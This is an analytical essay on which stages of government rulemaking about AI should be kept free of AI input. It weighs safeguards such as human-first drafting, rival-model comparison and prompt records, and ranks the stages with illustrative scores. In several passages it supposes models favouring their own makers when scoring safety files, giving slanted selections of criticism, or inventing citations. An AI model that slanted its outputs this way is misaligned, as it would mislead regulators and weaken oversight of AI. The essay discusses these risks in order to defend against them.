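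Clean inputs are hard to guarantee when a stage uses many documents. If each of 20 documents has a 10% chance of containing AI input, the chance that all 20 are free of it is about 12%. An agency will usually do better to read the important originals than to try to certify every document.

Reading at first hand helps more with some documents than others. If a developer used a chatbot to write its letter about the 72-hour deadline, the letter is still the developer's argument, and officials will read it as one. A colleague's briefing written with a chatbot is more dangerous because officials expect it to be neutral. The strict definition of a reserved stage would rule out both, so no agency could reserve a stage that involves letters from outsiders. A workable version is to keep AI out of everything the agency writes or commissions for the stage, and have people read the outsiders' material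 themselves.

| Stage | Main inputs | Whether people can read the originals | Input control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem framing | Incident reports, briefings, research, past enforcement findings | The main ones | Medium |
| Option generation | Problem statement, other countries' laws, outside proposals | Most of them | Medium |
| Impact assessment | Hundreds of studies, consultants' models, developers' figures | A small part | Low |
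| Legal drafting | The chosen option, statutes, court decisions | Yes | High |
| Consultation summaries | Public comments | Hundreds, but not tens of thousands | High for small consultations, low for large ones |
| Evaluation of compliance | Safety files, test results, transcripts | The files, but not all the transcripts | Medium |

Problem framing has the widest range of inputs, but officials can choose which to rely on. For example, at three minutes a page, one person can read 20-page reports on 40 serious incidents in 40 hours. The framing team can also interview the engineers and victims involved. If inspectors used AI in the previous round of enforcement, the team can ask for some of the inspection records as well as the findings.

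Impact assessments are the hardest stage to keep free of AI input. An analyst can read the study behind one cost estimate, but a forecast of how many developers will exceed 10^26 operations in training may depend on a consultant's model, which uses figures from the developers. If the consultant used AI to choose a growth rate, the analyst would have to rebuild the model to see how much that choice affected the forecast.

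Lawyers drafting a rule already work from statutes and court decisions, so keeping AI out of drafting would protect the wording well, but not the choice of which option the rule adopts.

A developer may have used AI to write its safety file, and even an inspector who reads all of it sees only what the developer chose to include. But the inspector can get firsthand evidence by rerunning the tests. The model's answers are AI output, but they are what the inspector is there to judge. Nobody else in the six stages can check a claim about a model so directly.

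### Order of work

Officials could write their own version first and let AI criticise it afterwards. This suits problem framing and legal drafting, where the text is short and a model can point out a forgotten harm or a loophole. Staff can see each suggestion as a proposed change to their own work, but this doesn't reveal whether the selection of criticisms is slanted. A model might list six sound objections to a strict deadline and only one, also sound, to a lenient definition. Staff who revised the draft to meet every objection would then weaken the rule.

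An agency that uses AI to avoid reading 50,000 comments saves no work if staff must first read them all and list the themes themselves. Staff could still read a few hundred comments and write down the themes before they see the AI tool's list.

For compliance, an agency could compare an inspector's score with a model's. techpartner.news' *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations* reports that Australia's Digital Transformation Agency has been exploring a similar arrangement for bids from government suppliers. If the two scores are close, the AI's assessment supports the decision. If they differ a lot, or the bidder's case study is rated unacceptable, a second person reviews it and the AI's score is set aside.

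Reviewing a safety file again when the inspector's and the model's scores are far apart would catch large errors, but a lenient model would still affect the results. Suppose a file deserves a 2 out of 5, the pass mark is 3, and the model gives it a 3.5. If a lenient inspector gives it a 3, the scores are close and the file passes without a second review. If a strict inspector gives it a 2, the gap triggers one. The model's score never decides anything directly, but strict inspectors have their scores questioned more often than lenient ones. A safety regulator should also have a second person review some of the files that pass, whether or not the scores agree.

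### AI may add but not remove

Under this measure, a model can suggest options but can't delete or rank the ones people wrote. The measure fits option generation best, because the model can add options that staff missed. Any strict option that staff wrote stays on the list, so the model never sets the agenda alone.

It misses crowding. Suppose staff list options at 30, 45 and 60 on the earlier strictness scale, and a model adds five more at 20, 24, 28, 32 and 35. All the staff's options remain, but the median falls from 45 to 31, and an official who likes compromises may now see 45 as strict. The agency can limit this by accepting only one or two additions, or by showing the staff's options separately.

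The same rule works for research in an impact assessment, where a model may add studies to the analyst's reading list but not remove any. In compliance, a model could flag transcripts for an inspector and never clear them. But if inspectors read only the flagged transcripts, any transcript the model doesn't flag is in effect cleared. Large consultations have the same weakness if officials read only the comments a model flags.

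The rule fails for legal text because adding words can weaken a duty. For example, adding "except for models used in research" could exempt most of what a developer does before release.

### Models from rival developers

An agency could also give the same task to models from two competing companies. Comparing their answers catches many random errors, such as an invented reference that only one model produces, and can reveal a model's bias towards its own maker. This is most useful in compliance cases, where the maker is often a party.

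Suppose a safety file deserves a 3.0. Every model adds 0.3 because it is biased towards the polished style of model-written text, and the maker's own model adds another 0.6. The maker's model gives the file 3.9 and a rival's model gives it 3.3. An inspector who compares the scores can detect the 0.6 of favouritism, but not the 0.3 that both models add. Switching to the rival's model still leaves the score 0.3 too high. Only a person's score, or a fact such as the result of a repeated test, could reveal that error.

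Comparing two models helps less with impact assessments. All 11 models that Trabelsi and colleagues tested overestimated AI salaries relative to comparable ones, so two models that agree on a high forecast of AI's growth may share the same fault. In problem framing, both models may leave out a harm that few people have written about. Disagreement can also mislead because answers vary with the prompt, as Carvão and colleagues warn. The agency should therefore repeat each request before it treats a gap between two companies' models as slant.

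### Keeping prompts and outputs

If staff and consultants keep every prompt and answer, a reviewer can check the prompts for leading questions, as Ascher recommends. The reviewer can also use these records to trace invented citations, like those in South Africa's policy, to their origin.

Records of AI use are most useful in problem framing, because a model's saved answer might show which harms staff considered and dropped, while the finished problem statement doesn't. In consultations and compliance, reviewers can rerun the saved task with a different model or compare the output with a sample of the same work done by people. Records are less useful in drafting, where the public can read the final text, though they may explain how an exemption got into the rule.

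Records of AI use can't reveal a problem until somebody reads them, which may be after the rule takes effect. Staff may also use AI without recording it. If a summary subtly favours developers, the bias is no easier to see in the saved copy than it was when an official first read it, so a reviewer still has to compare the summary with the originals.

The measures can work together, and the best choice differs by stage.

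| Stage | Most useful measure | Fault it catches | Fault it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem framing | People write first, and the agency keeps records | Forgotten harms, leading prompts | One-sided criticism, harms that everyone overlooks |
| Option generation | AI may add but not remove | Missing options | Crowding by similar options |
| Impact assessment | AI may add studies, and people set the assumptions | Overlooked studies | Overestimates of AI shared by models and studies |
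| Legal drafting | People write first, and AI looks for loopholes | Missing words such as "cumulative" | Loopholes the model doesn't mention |
| Consultation summaries | Rival models, with a human sample | Misfiled letters, one model's slant | A rare argument that both models and the sample miss |
| Evaluation of compliance | People score first, then rival models | Favour towards a model's own maker | Leniency that people and models share |

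## A worked ranking of the six stages

An agency that can protect only some stages has to weigh bearing, detectability and the burden of excluding AI. Nobody seems to have published scores for the six stages, so the numbers below are illustrative judgements. Readers can still use them to find which disagreements would change the ranking.

### Why bearing and detectability multiply

Give each stage three scores from 0 to 1. B is its bearing. U is the chance that a fault (an error or a slant) survives ordinary review, so it is high where detectability is low. C is the cost of exclusion. B × U is then the risk that an agency removes by reserving the stage, and

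B × U / C

is the risk removed per unit of cost.

Risk is B times U because a fault does harm only if it affects the rule and nobody catches it. If lawyers caught every fault in a draft, U would be 0 and so would the risk, however much the wording mattered. Adding B and U would still give drafting a risk score above 0 because the wording matters, even though AI could do no harm there.

Official guidance on comparing options that do well on some criteria and badly on others usually starts with a weighted sum. Analysts score each option on every criterion, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results. According to the UK civil service's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (Government Analysis Function, 2024), the sum is valid only if the trade-off between any two criteria doesn't depend on a third. A warning sign is that people answer "it depends" when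 asked for their preferences. Here, how much cost an agency should accept to protect a stage with more bearing does depend on a third criterion, how many faults reviewers miss. The guide suggests revising the criteria before trying a more complicated formula, and B × U does this by merging two criteria into one.

The guide also keeps cost out of the criteria and compares it with the total benefit at the end, as dividing by C does. Ratios make sense only if a score of 0 means none at all and 0.8 means twice as much as 0.4. The first condition is easy to meet, but the second is difficult when the scores are judgements.

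The formula leaves out the chance that AI input is faulty. If that chance is the same at every stage, leaving it out doesn't change the ranking.

### Scores for the invented rule

| Stage | B | U | C | Risk removed (B × U) | Risk removed per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem framing | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 3.2 |
| Option generation | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 | 1.6 |
| Evaluation of compliance | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
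| Legal drafting | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Impact assessment | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Consultation summaries | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.22 |

Problem framing gets 0.8 for bearing because it affects every duty in the rule, though other people make several decisions before any duty binds a developer. It also gets 0.8 for U because readers can't see the harms that a problem statement leaves out. It gets 0.2 for cost because AI would save perhaps only 20 working days.

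Option generation has the same bearing, because an official can choose only from options somebody has put forward. A second short list would reveal an omitted option, but few agencies write one, so U is 0.6. Excluding AI takes even less time than in framing, but staff may miss a serious option, which brings the cost to 0.3.

Compliance evaluation gets the full 1.0 for bearing because a finding applies to a named system with few or no further decisions in between. U is 0.6 because developers appeal unfair failures but don't report unfair passes. The cost is 0.8 because inspectors without AI can read only a small part of the test transcripts.

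In legal drafting, a single missing word can exempt a model, which justifies the 0.9. U is 0.3 because lawyers on several sides read the text closely. The cost is 0.5 because, without AI, drafters might take longer and miss loopholes.

An impact assessment can depend on one guess about the chance of an accident, but officials may overrule the assessment, so its bearing is 0.6. Outsiders can check its prices but not its long-range forecasts, so U is 0.5. The cost is 0.6 because, without AI, staff would have to leave many studies unread.

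Consultation summaries score 0.4 for bearing because an official still has to accept an objection before it can change the rule, and at this stage a US agency can't move far from its proposal. U is 0.5 because organised commenters look for their own arguments in the agency's reply, but individuals often don't. The cost score of 0.9 assumes tens of thousands of responses.

On these scores, reserving problem framing removes the most risk and costs the least, so an agency that could reserve only one stage should choose it. That choice doesn't depend on a ratio of risk to cost. The Government Analysis Function warns against using ratios to pick a single option because they leave out how much the decision-maker would pay for a larger benefit. Compliance evaluation comes second by risk alone, only 0.04 behind framing, but third per unit of cost because reserving it costs four times as much as reserving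 framing.

### What a limited budget buys

Reserving all six stages would cost 3.3 on this scale. An agency with a smaller budget has to choose which stages to reserve, and the Government Analysis Function accepts ratios for that choice. Staff rank the stages by risk removed per unit of cost and reserve them in that order until the budget runs out.

With a budget of 1.0, framing and option generation come first and together cost 0.5. Compliance evaluation is next but costs 0.8, so it doesn't fit. Staff can spend the remaining 0.5 on drafting instead, which brings the total risk removed to 1.39. Framing and compliance evaluation would also cost 1.0 together but would remove only 1.24. A budget of 1.3 would cover framing, option generation and compliance evaluation, and the risk removed would rise to 1.72.

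| Budget | Best set of stages to reserve | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Framing | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | Framing, options | 1.12 |
| 1.0 | Framing, options, drafting | 1.39 |
| 1.1 | Framing, options, impact assessment | 1.42 |
| 1.3 | Framing, options, compliance evaluation | 1.72 |
| 1.8 | Framing, options, compliance evaluation, drafting | 1.99 |
| 2.4 | All except consultation summaries | 2.29 |
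| 3.3 | All six | 2.49 |

In the row for 1.1, working down the list doesn't give the best result. Drafting has the better ratio, but impact assessment uses the whole budget and removes 0.03 more risk. Choosing the most valuable items that fit within a limit is called a knapsack problem, and the ratio method is a shortcut that doesn't always solve it. Six stages give only 64 possible sets, so a spreadsheet can check them all. But the 0.03 difference is far smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so an agency with a budget of 1.1 could reasonably choose either stage.

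An agency without a fixed budget has to decide how much cost it would accept to remove one unit of risk. If it would accept one unit, only framing and option generation are worth reserving. At two units, compliance evaluation and drafting are too, and impact assessment breaks even. At five, all six stages are worth reserving.

The European Commission's *‘Better regulation’ toolbox 2025* (2025) notes that ranking by net benefit (benefit minus cost) can give a different order from ranking by ratio, because a ratio does not reflect scale. If a unit of risk is worth five units of cost, compliance evaluation has a net benefit of 5 × 0.60 − 0.8 = 2.2, compared with 2.1 for option generation. A very cautious agency would therefore rank compliance evaluation second, while one more concerned with cost would rank option generation second.

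### Changing the scores

Legal drafting's place in the ranking is the easiest to dispute. Its U of 0.3 relies on lawyers noticing faults, but a developer's lawyers have no reason to point out that the word "cumulative" is missing. If subtle faults like this survive more often and U is 0.6, drafting's ratio rises to 1.08 and drafting moves above compliance evaluation, as it would with any U above about 0.42. An agency with a budget of 1.3 should still choose compliance evaluation as its third stage, because the three stages then remove 1.72 in total, compared with 1.66 if the third is drafting.

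If reviewers catch nearly every drafting fault, so that U is 0.05, drafting's ratio falls to 0.09 and drafting ranks last. Adding B and U and subtracting C would instead rank drafting fifth, ahead of consultation summaries, because its high bearing would count in full even though almost no faults survive review. With the original scores, the two formulas give the same order.

Where consultation summaries rank depends mostly on the number of responses. Officials can label answers from 200 people in about 12 hours, so for a small consultation C might be 0.1 instead of 0.9. The ratio then rises to 2.0, which moves summaries to second place. The same agency could therefore sensibly use AI for a large consultation but not for a small one.

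A more basic objection is that framing's bearing score of 0.8 includes its effect on the whole rule. If bearing means only how directly a stage's work becomes a duty, framing should score lowest. Scores for directness alone might be 0.3 for framing, 0.4 for options, 0.5 for impact assessment and 0.7 for consultation summaries, with the other two unchanged. Framing would still have the best ratio, at 1.2, followed by options at 0.8 and compliance evaluation at 0.75. But keeping AI out of framing would remove only 0.24 of risk, compared with 0.60 for compliance evaluation. Framing would stay first because it is cheap to protect, but an agency with plenty of money should then start with compliance evaluation.

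The chance of a fault may not be equal across stages either, since models would have the most opportunity to favour their makers in compliance work. If faulty input were twice as likely there as elsewhere, the ratio for compliance evaluation would double to 1.5, just below the ratio for options. The ratio for framing would fall if staff couldn't avoid AI-written briefings. If those briefings accounted for two thirds of the harm, it would fall to about 1.07, and options would rank first unless their inputs were just as hard to keep free of AI.

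These tests change one assumption at a time. The European Commission also recommends a global test, in which analysts vary all the weights at once, and scores can be tested the same way. The next table shows how far each ratio could move if every score might be 0.1 too high or too low, with scores capped at 1.0.

| Stage | Ratio | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem framing | 3.2 | 1.6 | 8.1 |
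| Option generation | 1.6 | 0.88 | 3.2 |
| Evaluation of compliance | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Legal drafting | 0.54 | 0.27 | 1.0 |
| Impact assessment | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| Consultation summaries | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.38 |

Only option generation could rank above framing. The three middle stages could fall in any order, and consultation summaries could rank no higher than fourth. The largest of these changes are unlikely because all three of a stage's scores would have to be wrong in the same direction.

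A person's general attitude to AI would probably affect the scores for every stage in a similar way. An enthusiast might think that reviewers catch more faults and that excluding AI sacrifices more benefit. If that lowers every U by 0.1 and raises every C by 0.1, all six ratios fall, but only impact assessment and drafting swap places in the ranking. Enthusiasts and sceptics may therefore agree on which stage to reserve first while disagreeing about whether to reserve any.

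A UK government note, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), shows how much can depend on a single score. In its worked example, raising the weight on one criterion from 50% to 60%, and lowering two others to compensate, moves option C from second to first. But option C's score on another criterion is 40 in an early table and 80 in the later ones. If the score were 40, option A would stay first under both sets of weights.

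### Which weights favour which view

The formula so far gives the three criteria equal weight. Because it multiplies them together, multiplying one criterion by a constant would change every stage's figure in proportion and leave the ranking the same. Weights therefore have to be exponents. Squaring B counts bearing twice, and leaving out C gives cost no weight.

| What counts | Formula | Top three stages | View it favours |
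|---|---|---|---|
| All three criteria equally | B × U / C | Framing 3.2, options 1.6, compliance 0.75 | Reserve the early stages |
| Cost counts twice | B × U / C² | Framing 16, options 5.3, drafting 1.1 | Reserve the early stages |
| Cost doesn't count | B × U | Framing 0.64, compliance 0.60, options 0.48 | Reserve the early stages, but only just |
| Bearing counts twice, cost doesn't count | B² × U | Compliance 0.60, framing 0.51, options 0.38 | Reserve the judging of AI systems |
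| Only bearing counts | B | Compliance 1.0, drafting 0.9, framing and options 0.8 | Reserve the judging of AI systems, then the legal text |

The criteria affect the result unequally even though their powers are equal. The note on options appraisal says that analysts should set weights by looking at how much the options differ. In its example, someone buying a family car may care a great deal about safety, but safety should have little effect on the choice if all the cars are about equally safe. Among the six stages, the highest score is 2.5 times the lowest for bearing, about 2.7 times for U, and 4.5 times for cost. Cost therefore separates the stages most, which helps the two early stages with low cost scores.

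No set of weights puts legal drafting first. Compliance evaluation scores higher than drafting on both bearing (B) and U, so drafting can beat it only if cost has a large weight. But framing scores better than drafting on cost, so a larger weight on cost favors framing over drafting. Even if U is left out, drafting beats compliance evaluation only when bearing has less than about 4.5 times the weight of cost, and it beats framing only when bearing has more than about 7.8 times the weight of cost, so it can't beat both.

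People who would reserve the legal text for humans could dispute the scores, but they also have an argument that the formula leaves out. They think those who must obey a rule are entitled to words that an accountable person chose, even if an AI draft would be faultless (U = 0). Ponce Solé's reserve of humanity similarly rests on the nature of discretion as well as the risk of mistakes.

Ascher's test, which would keep AI away from anything that takes as much work to check as to do, changes the scores more than the weights. C, the loss from excluding AI, depends on how carefully the agency would have used it. The C of 0.9 for consultation summaries assumes that officials would leave most of the AI's labels unchecked. If they had to check every label, AI would save little or nothing, and C might be 0.1. The checks would also catch more faults, so U might fall to 0.2. The ratio would then be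 0.8, which would put consultation summaries third, just ahead of compliance evaluation.

Reserving no stage makes sense only if the agency places a low value on removing risk or if U, the chance that a fault survives, is low at every stage. With the original scores, not even framing is worth reserving if the agency would accept less than about 0.31 units of cost to remove a unit of risk. If Caputo's audits of reviewers halved U at every stage, the order would stay the same, but only framing would still be worth reserving for an agency that would accept one unit of cost to remove a unit of risk. Audits are likely to help less with framing than with compliance evaluation, though, because auditors can rescore a safety file but have nothing to compare a problem statement with.

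### Judgements, linked stages and separate tasks

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the UK government's manual for appraising spending proposals, recommends against simple "weighting and scoring" because it lacks an objective basis and can reduce transparency. The six-stage table is open to that criticism because its costs are rough estimates and its B and U scores come from arguments and scattered experiments. An agency that wanted to rely on such a table would need several people, including some who enforce rules and some from outside government, to score the stages separately, and would have to record their reasons. It shouldn't ask a language model for the scores, because AI input would then help to decide where AI input is allowed.

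The Treasury also says in its *Green Book Review 2025 one year on* that it doesn't allocate funding simply by ranking projects with different objectives by their benefit-cost ratios. That warning applies less here, because reserving any of the six stages serves the same objective of keeping faults out of AI rules. But the cost scores mix different things. In framing, C is mostly staff time. In compliance evaluation, much of it is the risk to the public that inspectors without AI will miss a rare but serious failure in the transcripts. An agency might prefer to subtract that risk from the risk removed instead of counting it as a cost.

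The risk removed at several stages can't simply be added up, because the stages affect one another. People who write options without AI may notice that the problem statement is slanted. If they corrected a third of its faults, reserving option generation alone would remove about 0.69 of risk, more than the 0.64 from reserving framing alone. Reserving both would remove 1.12, not the sum of 1.33. Stages can also reinforce each other. For example, a careful human problem statement does little good if a model then offers only weak options. HM Treasury makes a related point that a group of projects meant to transform something is often worth more than the sum of its parts, so dividing its value among them isn't meaningful.

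Tasks within a stage also differ, and research on automation has long considered what to automate task by task. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. It distinguishes four kinds of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out. Designers can automate each to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. All four occur in most stages of rulemaking. An inspector, for instance, collects test results, analyses them, decides whether they are adequate, and issues a finding. Under this model, an agency could automate most of the collection and leave the decision to the inspector.

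Parasuraman and colleagues judge automation mainly by how it affects the performance of the people who work with it, and secondarily by its reliability and the consequences of wrong decisions. B × U / C covers only the secondary criteria. If officials who use a model to frame problems gradually lose the ability to frame them, the harm extends to later rules, and reserving framing is worth more than its ratio indicates.

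Jamieson and Skraaning criticise models of levels of automation. Drawing on twenty years of realistic simulator studies in which people controlled complex processes with automated help, they report that models from human factors research did little to predict how well people performed. Their evidence comes from process control, not government offices, but it is still a reason to try out a division of work on real files before adopting it.

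Dividing a stage by task can change the ranking a lot, as compliance evaluation shows. Most of the cost of keeping AI out of this stage comes from the transcripts, while reading 20 safety files takes only about 300 hours. Suppose an agency has people score the files without AI, at a cost of 0.2, and lets a model search the transcripts for dangerous answers. Even if the files account for only half of the stage's risk, keeping AI out of them removes 0.30 of risk, or 1.5 per unit of cost. Reserving framing, option generation and the scoring of safety files for people would then remove 1.42 of risk at a cost of 0.7, slightly more than the best set of whole stages removes at a cost of 1.0.
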